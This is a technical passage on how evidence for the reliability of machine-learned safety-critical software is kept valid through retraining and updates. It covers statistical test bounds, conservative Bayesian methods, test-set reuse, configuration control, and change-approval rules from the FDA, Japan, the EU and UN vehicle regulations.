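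Redundancy looks more promising, but different versions of a program can fail together. If three versions vote and each fails once in a million inputs, independent failures would almost never coincide. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, however, far more failures coincided than independence predicts. Butler and Finelli show how easily a tester could miss this. Suppose each version fails at 10⁻⁴ per hour and coincident failures occur at 10⁻⁵ per hour. A year of testing would probably reveal no coincident failures, and a tester who then assumed independence would claim a system failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The same risk applies to the runway system's three networks.

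Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, in which an observer starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. For an observer who starts from complete ignorance and sees t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Without a strong prior belief in its reliability, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failure. A strong prior belief raises that figure, but the estimate then depends mostly on the belief and not on the test. In one published example, an observer who wants a median time to failure of 10⁶ hours and tests for only 10³ must believe in roughly the 10⁶ figure before testing starts.

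Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and thought their message still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the doubts were now about the test equipment and the oracle, which decides whether each output is right. They also denied having set a fixed limit such as 10⁻⁴, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

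Some engineers have defended DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, on the grounds that the 10⁻⁹ demonstration is infeasible. DO-178B asks for good development practice and no numerical proof. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty remains whether or not anyone puts a number on it. An assessor can therefore use testing to support a moderate claim about one version, but a stronger claim needs other support, such as the proofs in the previous section or an independent safety function that makes the component less critical.

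### What a change does to the evidence

The 3/N rule applies to one version, so a new version starts again at N = 0. Take a fleet of 500 units that each run for 300 hours a month. Together they collect 150,000 hours a month, and the best possible bound depends on how long each version stays in service:

| Time between versions | Fleet hours per version | 95% bound per hour, if nothing fails |
|---|---|---|
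| One month | 150,000 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Three months | 450,000 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| One year | 1.8 million | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Ten years | 18 million | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ |

If versions are replaced monthly, failure-free service alone cannot show that any version's failure rate is below about 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. That bound is reached only at the end of the month; halfway through, it is twice as high. Updating less often lowers the bound in proportion, but even after ten years unchanged, a version's bound would still be more than 100 times higher than 10⁻⁹ per hour.

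Littlewood and Strigini argue that nothing limits the harm a bad fix can do, so a developer should not add up the hours run by successive versions, even though most updates are improvements. To be confident that a fix introduced no new fault, an engineer has to run the changed software for a long time without seeing one.

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) report in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronics, accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. They think this is too strict. A small change can make a system much less reliable, but it rarely does, so the old record is still relevant to some degree, though it is hard to say how much.

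### Carrying evidence from an old version to a new one

Conservative Bayesian inference is one way to quantify it. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a complete prior distribution, and hardly anyone can justify every detail of one. In the conservative variant, the assessor states a few beliefs she can defend, considers every prior compatible with them and takes the most pessimistic result.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, applied this to an old system A and its replacement B, such as the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear reactor. Their measure is the probability of failure on demand, meaning the chance that the system fails when something calls on it to act. The assessor supplies two beliefs:

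P(pfd_A ≤ p_A) = 1 − α and P(pfd_B ≤ pfd_A) = c.

Here α is her doubt about the old system and c is her confidence that the new one is no worse. Before any test of B, and provided c is greater than α, the worst case for its expected probability of failure is

1 − (c − α)(1 − p_A).

Suppose she is 99% sure that A fails less than once in 1,000 demands and 90% sure that B is no worse. The worst-case probability that B fails on a demand is then 0.11, because the 10% chance that B is worse includes the possibility that it always fails. Failure-free tests of B quickly reduce this to 0.005 after ten demands and 0.00104 after 1,000. After 10,000 it is 0.001, and it cannot fall below this value, which is p_A.

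The floor disappears if the assessor also gives the old system some chance of being perfect. With a 50% chance of perfection and the other beliefs unchanged, 10,000 failure-free demands bring the worst case down to about 0.00004. Assuming that chance of perfection may be reasonable for a few hundred lines of shutdown logic, but it is hard to defend for an image classifier, whose developers expect it to misclassify an ordinary image occasionally.

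Littlewood and colleagues also warn that an assessor who is certain that B is no worse than A would be too optimistic if she used her whole distribution for A as the prior for B. In one of their examples, A has an expected failure probability of about 0.001. After 100,000 clean demands on B, the worst-case expected failure probability for B is 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, but using the distribution for A as the prior gives 8.9 × 10⁻⁶, about a third as much. This prior is optimistic because an improvement may remove only the faults that tests would have found easily, so that B passes its tests but still has the rare faults.

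All these results assume that B does the same job in the same environment, and that demands are independent with a constant probability of failure. They also require a defensible value for c. Salako and colleagues give several cases where an assessor can find one. For instance, if the new version only adds an independent safety monitor, it should not fail on any demand that the old version handled, so c can be close to 1. After a bug fix, c depends on how often similar fixes have made things worse.

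A retrained network is harder to assess because training can change every weight, so nobody can argue that the new failures are a subset of the old ones. The remaining evidence is the developer's record with earlier releases. With no prior knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives (n + 1)/(n + 2) as the chance that the next attempt succeeds after n successes in n attempts. Twelve good monthly releases therefore give c = 13/14, or 93%. Even this is generous, because it assumes somebody knows that all twelve were no worse than their predecessors. The fleet above could not have shown that for failures rarer than about one in 50,000 hours.

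More recent work has extended the method but has not settled the case of retraining. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive worst-case probabilities that software will run without failure in future. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes releasing vehicles in stages, with limited early deployment and conservative predictions that tighten as the vehicles accumulate safe operation.

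*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much new testing old evidence can replace. In its numerical example, a car has driven in a city through autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. If the assessor is 90% confident that the new season is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. The benefit levels off. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the first 1,000 winter ones raise confidence in the safety target from 84% to 90%, and further ones add little. The software stays the same throughout, and the paper leaves software updates to future work, so a developer cannot use the 1,000-to-120 ratio for a retrained model.

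### Why retraining after a failed test weakens the test

Suppose an assessor wants 95% confidence that a model fails in fewer than 1% of cases. She requires 300 trials without a failure, because a model that fails in 1% of cases passes with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%.

Now suppose that the developer tries again after each failure. If 20 models each truly fail in 1% of cases and each has an independent attempt, the chance that at least one passes is

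1 − (1 − 0.049)²⁰ ≈ 63%.

The model that passes is no better than the other 19. An assessor who receives only its test report sees 300 clean trials and cannot tell that the result was probably luck.

Retraining on the failures undermines the test in a different way. A model with a 1% failure rate will fail about three of the 300 cases. If the developer adds those three to the training data, the next version may pass all 300 because it has learned them, while its failure rate on new cases stays near 1%. This can happen on the second attempt, without any luck. Testing on new cases reveals the problem. A model that passes all the old cases but fails four of 300 new ones does not meet the requirement.

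### Fresh data, a logged limit and the reusable holdout

Collecting fresh test data for each attempt prevents the model from learning the test. The developer can still train on the failed cases and keep them as a regression test to show that old faults have not returned, but these cases no longer count towards the failure rate.

Fresh data does not solve the problem of repeated luck, so the assessor also has to agree on a maximum number of attempts beforehand and log each one. With up to k attempts, she can keep the overall risk of passing a bad model at 5% by allowing each attempt a risk of 0.05/k. The number of failure-free trials becomes

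N = ln(0.05/k) / ln(0.99).

For one attempt this is 299, which the example rounded to 300, and for 20 attempts it is 597. Allowing for 20 attempts therefore only roughly doubles the number of trials required, provided that the number of attempts is known. Sometimes attempts go unlogged. Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, before it released Llama 4.

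The number of trials needed also depends on how much the developer learns from each failure. If the assessor replies only "failed", the test cases cannot influence the next version, and the formula holds even when she reuses the same hidden cases. Three attempts then need 408 trials. If she hands over the first failed case each time, the next version can depend on which case it was. After one failure among N cases there are N possible successors, and after two there are about N². A worst-case bound has to cover all of them, which takes roughly 1,800 trials for three attempts. Developers need to see failures to fix them, so it makes sense to let them study one set of cases in full and keep another set hidden, telling them only whether the system passed.

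Dwork and colleagues proposed a more elaborate arrangement of this sort in *The reusable holdout* (2015). The developer sends each question, such as how accurate a new model is, to an algorithm that holds the held-out data. The algorithm compares the accuracy on the training data with that on the held-out data. If the two agree within a threshold, it returns the training figure, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out cases. Otherwise it returns the held-out figure with random noise added and counts that answer against a fixed limit. Once the limit is reached, the developer needs new held-out data.

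The reusable holdout works well for averages over large data sets. It works less well for rare failures, because it adds noise to hide the influence of any single case, and a single case can decide a test that permits no failures. A developer could use it to choose between designs and still need an untouched data set for the final test.

### Do benchmark studies show that reuse is harmless?

Machine-learning researchers have reused the same public test sets for years, which seems to have done little harm. Recht and colleagues, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), built new test sets for two image benchmarks by following the original procedures. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Models that had gained most on the old test gained even more on the new one, which is the opposite of what overfitting would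 produce. The researchers attributed the drop in accuracy to slightly harder images.

Roelofs and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), studied over 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. Entrants could see their scores on a public test set as often as the rules allowed, but a private set decided the final result. The two scores mostly agreed, and the researchers found little evidence of serious overfitting.

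Part of the explanation may be that competing models make similar mistakes, as Mania and colleagues argued in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Reuse* (2019). The 63% above assumes that the 20 candidates fail independently. If they all failed on the same cases, they would pass or fail together and the figure would drop to 4.9%. Real candidates are somewhere in between, so 63% is too high for many projects.

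But this reassurance does not extend to a safety test, for three reasons. First, benchmark scores are based on many errors. A model that gets a quarter of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images wrong makes 12,500 mistakes, and learning three of them would improve its score by only 0.006 percentage points, whereas learning three cases in the 300-trial test turns a failure into a pass. Second, Kaggle's entrants received a score but not the failed cases, while a certification team normally investigates each failure in detail. Third, retraining on particular failures makes successive models differ on the cases that decide the result, so similarity between models offers little protection there.

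Recht and colleagues' result is also less reassuring for an assessor, who has to know the actual failure rate, than for a researcher, who mainly wants to know which model is best. The models kept their ranking, but their failure rates rose considerably on images collected by nearly the same method, even without overfitting. Neither study measured failures as rare as one in 10,000 cases. Until someone does, it is safer to assume that reusing a test makes it unreliable for measuring rare failures.

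### Configuration control before approval

Configuration control means keeping track of which version of the system each piece of evidence describes. It starts with a baseline, a stored and uniquely identified copy of everything that determines the system's behaviour. For a trained model, this includes the weights, the data, the training and conversion software, and any thresholds or filters around the model. The developer has to store the weights themselves because rerunning the same training program can produce different weights.

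When somebody proposes a change, the engineers assess its impact and decide which evidence to renew. Since they cannot trace the effects of new weights, they should assume after retraining that any behaviour may have changed. Other changes are easier to contain:

| Change | Evidence that carries over | Work to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained weights | Requirements and hazard assessment; checks on unchanged data | All tests and proofs of behaviour, with a final test on fresh data |
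| Same weights in a shorter number format | Evidence about data and training | Comparison of outputs; tests on the target computer; proofs that relied on the exact weights |
| New threshold for the input filter | Tests of the network alone | Tests of the filter and of the whole system |
| Narrower operating domain | Results by condition, for the conditions that remain | Fresh tests in the remaining domain; evidence that the system stays inside it |

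The last row can mislead. A developer whose network fails at night may reasonably exclude night operation, but if she draws the new boundary around the failures she has seen, the remaining test cases will necessarily contain no failures. Only cases collected after she drew the boundary can show whether the exclusion worked.

Next, the developer repeats the tests and compares the two versions case by case. Suppose the old version failed 100 of 10,000 cases and the new one fails 90. Retraining may have fixed 60 cases and broken 50 others, for a net improvement of 10. The assessor should look at the 50 new failures first, particularly if they cluster in one part of the operating domain.

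The freeze point is the moment after which nothing in the baseline may change before approval. Test hours count toward the final claim only from that point, and any later change, however small, starts a new attempt. Under the 3/N rule, a claim of 10⁻⁴ per hour takes 30,000 failure-free hours. Twenty test units running day and night need about nine weeks to accumulate them, so the model must be frozen at least that long before the deadline.

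An assessor can look for signs of poor control over retraining. The checksum of the delivered model may not match the one in the final test report, or reports in the same safety case may describe different versions. She can also count the trained models in the developer's storage. If there are 40 and the log lists three attempts, she should ask how the developer chose those three and what data informed the choice.

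### Changing software between flights: the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. Machine-learned software began flying it in December 2022 under a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In September 2023 it flew close-range mock combat against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. DARPA announced in April 2024 that the programme's teams had made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

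Such a campaign provides very little statistical evidence. Even if every flight had lasted two hours and used the same software, 42 failure-free hours would only put an upper bound of about seven per 100 hours on the failure rate. With changes between flights, any one version has even fewer hours of testing.

The teams could fly anyway because safety did not depend on the learned software alone. Safety pilots on board could switch it off and take over, and according to DARPA they never had to during the mock combat. That result is encouraging, but it covers only a few versions of the software, flown in prepared exercises with an alert pilot in the cockpit. A manufacturer could not use it to support unsupervised operation, because the pilot was part of the system under test.

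Later work has also kept a pilot in the cockpit. In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A with a safety pilot while its software flew it. The Air Force also began converting more F-16s for autonomy tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, under a project called VENOM. The pilots of these aircraft can start or stop individual algorithms during flight.

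## Getting approval in advance for later changes

A manufacturer that needs a new approval for every retrained model will update its product less often, even when it knows how to improve it. With a predetermined change plan, the regulator reviews the planned changes together with the original product, and later changes that stay within the plan need no separate approval.

In effect, the regulator approves versions that nobody has trained yet. No outside reviewer will see a new version before people depend on it, so the regulator has to judge whether the tests in the plan would stop a bad one.

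### From a discussion paper to a statute

Medical device regulators have developed the idea furthest. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a "predetermined change control plan" in a discussion paper in April 2019 and returned to it in an action plan in January 2021. Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a change that is consistent with an approved plan does not need the new application it would normally require.

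The FDA then gave detailed advice in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), first published as a draft in April 2023. In August 2025, the FDA replaced it with a new edition under the same title, which keeps the three-part plan. The statute covers every kind of device, so the agency has also drafted general advice, *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*.

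The guidance does not bind manufacturers, although the statute does. In the FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), officials stressed that plans are optional and that a manufacturer can still apply separately for each change. A manufacturer that wants a plan must include it in an application for premarket approval (for the riskiest devices), 510(k) clearance (for devices substantially equivalent to one already on the market) or De Novo classification (for new types of device with lower risks). If the agency and the manufacturer cannot agree on the plan, the manufacturer can withdraw it and still get the device authorised.

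### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends limiting these to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The description also covers whether people or software will implement each change, whether all devices will receive the same change, and how often devices will be updated.

Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same type, accepting images from another make of scanner and, in some cases, improving performance for a particular group of patients. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle*, a 2024 comparison of American and European rules, also counts slight adaptations of the intended use as acceptable. The FDA's final text is stricter. The device must keep its intended use, and the agency expects that only a few changes to the device's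 more detailed indications for use, such as naming an additional compatible device, will be suitable.

The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It has four components:

- Data management covers how the manufacturer will collect and label new data and keep the test data away from the people who train the model.
- Retraining practices cover which processing steps may change and what triggers retraining, for instance a certain amount of new data or signs of drift.
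- Performance evaluation covers the study design, the measures, the statistical tests and the results that count as a pass.
- Update procedures cover how the new version reaches users, what the manufacturer tells them and how it will monitor the result.

The evaluation should compare each new version with both the original device and the latest modified one. Suppose the original detects 90% of dangerous episodes and the plan allows a loss of up to two percentage points. If the manufacturer compared each version only with its predecessor, ten updates could lower detection to 70% without failing a test. If each version is also compared with the original, any version that detects less than 88% fails.

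The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, both alone and in combination, because changes that are harmless alone can interact. For example, a manufacturer might retrain an X-ray model on images from its existing machines and separately show that the old model works on a new machine. Neither step shows that the retrained model works on the new machine.

A table should link every planned change to its methods for data, retraining, evaluation and release. An assessor can start by checking this table for changes with no evaluation method, because nobody has worked out how to test them.

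### An entry that fits and one that does not

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that analyses heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The plan requires the reduction to be significant and the sensitivity (the share of real episodes that the software detects) to stay within a set margin of the original device's.

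The FDA leaves the figures as letters, so suppose that the original detects 90% of episodes and gives ten false alarms per patient per day, and that the margin is two percentage points. The plan's entry might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Change | Retrain the existing model on new recordings from the same types of sensor and the same patient population |
| Data | New recordings from several hospitals; a separate test set that the training team cannot open |
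| Pass | Significantly fewer false alarms than the original; sensitivity statistically shown to be above 88% |
| Release | New version number, updated label and a notice to hospitals |
| If it fails | Record the failure and keep the old version in use |

A retrained version that detects 89.5% of episodes and gives six false alarms a day could pass if the test is large enough to rule out a true sensitivity below 88%. The manufacturer could then release it without submitting a new application and keep the evidence in its own quality records.

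In the FDA's contrasting scenario, the retrained model has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate as before, but it can now also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this ability but needs a new submission to do so, because the plan has no method for testing predictions of a future state. The risks are also different, since an early warning could lead staff to treat a patient who would have remained stable.

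Other examples in the guidance show where the FDA draws the line:

| Device | Within the plan | Outside the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Skin-lesion software for primary care | Two more smartphones whose cameras meet the agreed specification | A thermographic camera, or a version that patients use themselves |
| X-ray software that finds misplaced feeding tubes | Higher sensitivity after retraining, and more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung in the same images |
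| Imaging system that highlights possible cancers | Faster detection without falling below the agreed accuracy | Patients outside the intended population |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for a specified group of patients | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |

In the ventilator example, the manufacturer planned the change but could not follow the method it had agreed to. A reference standard determines which answers count as correct, so changing it can make a worse model look better. The FDA therefore requires a new submission even though the description of modifications covers the change.

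### How a plan fails in use

The FDA wants the protocol to rule out releasing a version with an unresolvable failure, but it lets the manufacturer repeat a failed test if an investigation finds a cause unrelated to the plan. That is sensible if a damaged file spoiled the first test, but repeated retests bring back the risk of a version passing by chance. As during certification, an assessor should therefore ask for a log of every attempt, including those for versions that were never released to users.

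Local changes are harder to track. The guidance allows a plan to adapt devices differently for particular hospitals or even patients. Two hospitals may then use the same product with different models, and an accident report that gives only the product's name will not identify which model was involved. Each version therefore needs its own record and label. If a device in service runs a version that is missing from the manufacturer's records, that is a clear sign that the manufacturer has lost control of the changes.

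A manufacturer has to apply again to widen the plan, and probably needs a new submission for a significant change outside it. Deviating from the plan generally makes the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", which can lead to seizure or an injunction.

When a company seeks 510(k) clearance by comparing its device with an existing one, the statute requires it to use the version that the FDA authorised, without any changes later made under the plan. A modified version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. Without this rule, a series of manufacturers could each compare its device with a predecessor that the FDA had never examined.

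### How many devices have plans

Most AI devices still have no plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of the 168 devices (16.7%) that the agency authorised in 2024. Fifteen of those 28 devices were in radiology. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, May 2026) reported on a research letter by Dabek and colleagues that also found low use and called it a "missed opportunity".

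These figures count permissions to make changes, whether or not manufacturers have used them. At least one manufacturer has. Fibresolve is software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its original authorisation included a plan for changes, and *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under that plan. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and for specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the new version could not perform materially worse than the old one in the subgroups tested. The plan still uses the terms of the 2019 discussion paper, "pre-specifications" for the description of changes and "algorithm change protocol" for the method.

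The guidance also covers "continuous learning", which the FDA defines as changes that software puts into effect automatically. This definition covers more than on-board adaptation. A manufacturer's server could retrain a model overnight, run the agreed tests and distribute the new version without human involvement, but this would still be a batch update. A device that adjusts its own parameters at the bedside may have no separate version for anyone to test first. The FDA will consider plans for automatic changes and suggests that manufacturers set "boundaries or guardrails" for them.

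In late 2024, FDA official Jessica Paulsen said the agency had not authorised any adaptive AI device, Healthcare Dive reported. *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for supervising medical AI after release, counts more than 1,500 authorised machine-learning devices by June of that year and describes marketed devices as generally locked. As of October 2026, the FDA does not appear to have announced the authorisation of an adaptive device, so manufacturers have no authorised example to follow.

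### Japan's IDATEN scheme

Japan has a similar scheme called IDATEN (Improvement Design within Approval for Timely Evaluation and Notice), based on a 2019 amendment to its medical device law. The regulator, the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA), confirms a change plan during the approval review. The manufacturer can then get the approval amended quickly for changes within the plan.

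If a change stays within the plan, an American manufacturer documents it internally and does not need to amend its authorisation. In Japan, the approval itself changes and, as the scheme's name indicates, the manufacturer notifies the authorities. This gives the authorities more current information about what is on the market but adds a step for the manufacturer.

Japanese authorities issued the procedure for confirming plans in August 2020 and sample application texts for medical software in December 2023, according to a PMDA list. The industry is still looking for ways to make the scheme more useful. JFMDA's *Final Study Report for Review of SaMD utilizing AI* (2026), from Japan's federation of device associations, has a section on using IDATEN effectively and also examines how far the concept of "product identification" is necessary. That concept is hard to apply when each copy of a product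 may change in its own way.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act starts from the opposite direction. It does not create a separate application for a change plan, but exempts planned changes from the duty to repeat the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after every substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines the term, and a provider can apply the definition in two steps:

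1. Did the initial conformity assessment foresee or plan the change? If so, it is not a substantial modification.
2. If not, does the change affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or alter the intended purpose? If it does either, it is a substantial modification.

An unplanned change does not always require a new assessment. For example, correcting a spelling mistake on a screen would not normally affect the system's compliance or purpose.

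Under Article 43(4), when a system continues to learn in use, changes to the system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The Act thus permits learning in use, but Article 15 requires the provider to address feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become inputs for its later operation.

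For example, software might recommend pressure settings to the operators of a city's gas network. The provider plans to retrain it every spring on the previous winter's readings and sets limits on its errors. A retrained version that stays within those limits falls under the exception. If the provider later lets the software operate the valves itself, the intended purpose changes and the system needs a new assessment.

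The type of system determines whether anyone outside the company has approved the plan. For most uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including safety components in gas supply, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so it can write the plan, judge it adequate and later decide that a change falls within it. For AI in products such as medical devices, an independent assessment body will often be involved. The exception is worded the same for both groups, but it provides much less outside scrutiny when the provider does its own assessment.

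*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act also does not specify how precisely a provider must define the permitted changes, and that its concept of substantial modification has no direct equivalent in EU medical device law. The paper treats the American plan as the most developed model. Until official guidance exists, a provider can reasonably use the FDA's three parts as a template, but following them does not guarantee compliance with European law.

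That guidance was still in preparation in mid-2026. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported that the Commission's AI Office was developing guidelines on substantial modification, among other subjects. The Commission had already published separate draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force in July 2026, set fixed dates for the high-risk rules and gave providers more time than the original Act allowed. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classified by use and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products.

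A separate proposal would add change plans to the EU's medical device rules. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* explains that an update can currently count as both a significant change under device law and a substantial modification under the AI Act. A plan valid under only one of these laws would be of little help to the manufacturer, so the two laws' exceptions for planned changes need to cover the same changes.

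### Machinery with self-evolving behaviour

The EU Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from 20 January 2027, always requires an independent conformity assessment for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. An example is a camera system that stops a robot when somebody comes too close. A manufacturer cannot avoid this assessment by following harmonised standards, as it can for some other machinery. The requirement also applies to a safety system of this kind that is built into a machine and never sold separately, but the assessment then covers only that system.

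The phrase fits on-board adaptation better than a fixed model, since a network that stopped changing after it learned in the factory does not evolve in use. If the phrase covers only systems that evolve in use, fixed models would not automatically require outside assessment. A manufacturer that wants to rely on this narrower reading should settle the question with an assessment body early.

The regulation allows machines to learn, but the manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards from foreseeable changes in the machine's behaviour, and the machine must stay within its defined task and movement space. The manufacturer must also set limits for the safety functions. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including during a learning phase.

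For example, a robot arm might have a safety limit of 250 mm per second when a person is nearby. It is allowed to save time by learning a shorter path, but not by raising the limit, even if it has never hit anyone. If it can also learn which objects count as people, the protection could get worse even though the limit stays at 250 mm per second. An assessor therefore has to check what activates the limit as well as the limit itself.

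Under the regulation, a change is a substantial modification only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk so that the machine needs certain further protective measures. As under the AI Act, a documented plan can keep a change outside the definition, but the machine must still meet the safety requirements after the change.

The Omnibus sets August 2028 as the date for the AI Act's duties on AI in products. This is about 18 months after the Machinery Regulation begins to apply, so manufacturers should prepare for the machinery rules first. The AI Act's duties may later apply to a component directly or only through machinery law, depending on how the amended Act treats each product law. A manufacturer should check the consolidated text before planning one assessment for both laws.

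### Vehicles

UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, governs software updates in vehicles. Authorities certify a manufacturer's software update management system, which is the set of procedures the manufacturer uses to identify, assess, test and record updates. The certificate lasts at most three years. Authorities therefore approve the process in advance, but not a list of future changes.

For each update, the manufacturer must determine whether it affects a function covered by type approval, the official approval of a vehicle model. An update to the music player probably won't affect one. If new braking software changes what the authority approved, the manufacturer needs an extension or a new approval before releasing the software. The regulation is less permissive in this respect than an FDA plan, which can cover changes that would otherwise need a new decision.

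Regulation 156 does not expressly forbid learning in use, but its rules are written for software with identifiable versions. It defines an update as a package that brings software to a new version, and the manufacturer must keep data for checking each version's integrity. A car that adjusts its own steering network receives no package, and its weights soon stop matching the recorded ones. Cars have long stored learned values, for instance to compensate for gearbox wear, and nobody treats every adjustment as a software update. Treating a steering network's adjustments the same way would leave safety-critical changes outside the update rules.

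On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted its first global rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case, operate a safety management system and monitor vehicles in service. According to minutes published by GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair explained that the drafts rely more on these elements than on strict tests with pass marks.

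A safety case can accommodate change more easily than a fixed test can, because the manufacturer can use it to explain how it will keep each later version safe. It does not by itself allow cars to learn on the road, since the manufacturer would still have to show that a vehicle remained safe after changing itself. The UN's informal working group on automated driving (ADS IWG) lists system updates as a topic for future work.

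The type-approval version is not yet binding. It is draft Regulation 185, which countries have six months to oppose (United Nations, 2026). The UN received the draft on 28 July 2026, so it cannot be adopted through this procedure before late January 2027.

### Faster corrections and unforeseen harms

The case for advance approval is that delaying a change can also harm people. The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) submission within 90 days, not counting time the applicant spends answering questions. Suppose a known weakness causes ten missed diagnoses a week across all users, and a retrained model would prevent them. About 130 diagnoses would be missed during a 90-day review. With a plan approved in advance, the manufacturer could release the correction as soon as it passed the agreed tests.

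The burden of a new assessment may also discourage manufacturers from correcting their models. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* argues that European manufacturers often keep their models static for this reason, while changes in patients and clinical practice gradually make the models less accurate. Fibresolve shows that a plan can produce a tested update, but one case does not show that plans generally make corrections faster. The low uptake of plans may also mean that many manufacturers find them too much work for changes they may never make.

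The main objection is that a plan can test only for harms that somebody foresaw. The Tokyo Foundation's *Delivering on the Promise of Medical AI* warns that changes after release may make a product worse and that neither developers nor regulators can easily anticipate how its performance will change. Suppose a retrained heart monitor detects more episodes overall but misses more in patients with pacemakers. If the plan does not test those patients separately, the new version can still pass. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will respond to risks and high-risk patient groups that nobody had recognised, which implies that a plan will not identify them all.

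Ordinary approval can suffer from the same oversight, since the manufacturer and the regulator may both forget patients with pacemakers. But with a new application, a reviewer sees the results for the finished version and can ask a question that nobody thought of when writing the plan. The uptake studies do not compare injuries or recalls under the two arrangements, so they cannot show how often this extra review prevents harm. It probably matters most when retraining can change behaviour across the whole range of inputs, and least when a device gains compatibility with another camera of known quality.

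Generative AI makes it harder to foresee what needs testing. Software that writes medical advice can give an unsafe answer in many more ways than a classifier that chooses between two labels. Developers may use another language model to judge the answers and select the better of two versions of the software, but the selected version can then score well and reach patients with errors that the judge consistently overlooks. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) reports that a 2026 FDA discussion paper suggests manufacturers could benchmark modified devices again, but does not specify what evidence is needed for a change selected by such a judge. It proposes an independent clinical evaluation of the change, even when an authorised plan covers it.

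## Checking each update before release

A change plan sets out the tests that a new version must pass, but someone still has to run them for every release. A developer without a plan must do the same work before an assessor will accept the new version. For a batch update, the developer states the reason for the change, identifies the safety claims it affects, repeats old tests and adds new ones. The developer then runs the new version in the background alongside the current one, releases it in stages and keeps the ability to restore the previous version.

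### The release procedure

Suppose a manufacturer has 2,000 driverless forklifts in warehouses. A camera system stops each forklift when a person is in the way, but it has begun to miss workers who wear a new type of reflective jacket.

The manufacturer first writes down the fault, the change meant to fix it, and the result that would count as a fix, such as detecting 99% of workers in the new jackets. This exposes unnecessary changes. If the release also contains faster image-processing code, that is a separate change and needs its own reason. But this record covers only intended effects, so it cannot reveal side effects.

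Next, engineers go through the safety case and mark every claim that the change could weaken. After retraining, that means every claim about what the camera system detects. They also have to trace how its output affects the components that use it. If the new model detects people sooner but loses track of them for a fraction of a second, the brakes may release too early, even though the camera and brakes each pass their own tests. Engineers can find such conflicts only if somebody knows that one component depends on the other.

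The third step is testing. Fixed tests stay the same from release to release and show whether an old fault has returned. New tests check the correction and any hazard discovered since the last release. Neither can reveal a kind of failure that nobody thought to test for, and the fixed tests become less informative as developers learn what is in them.

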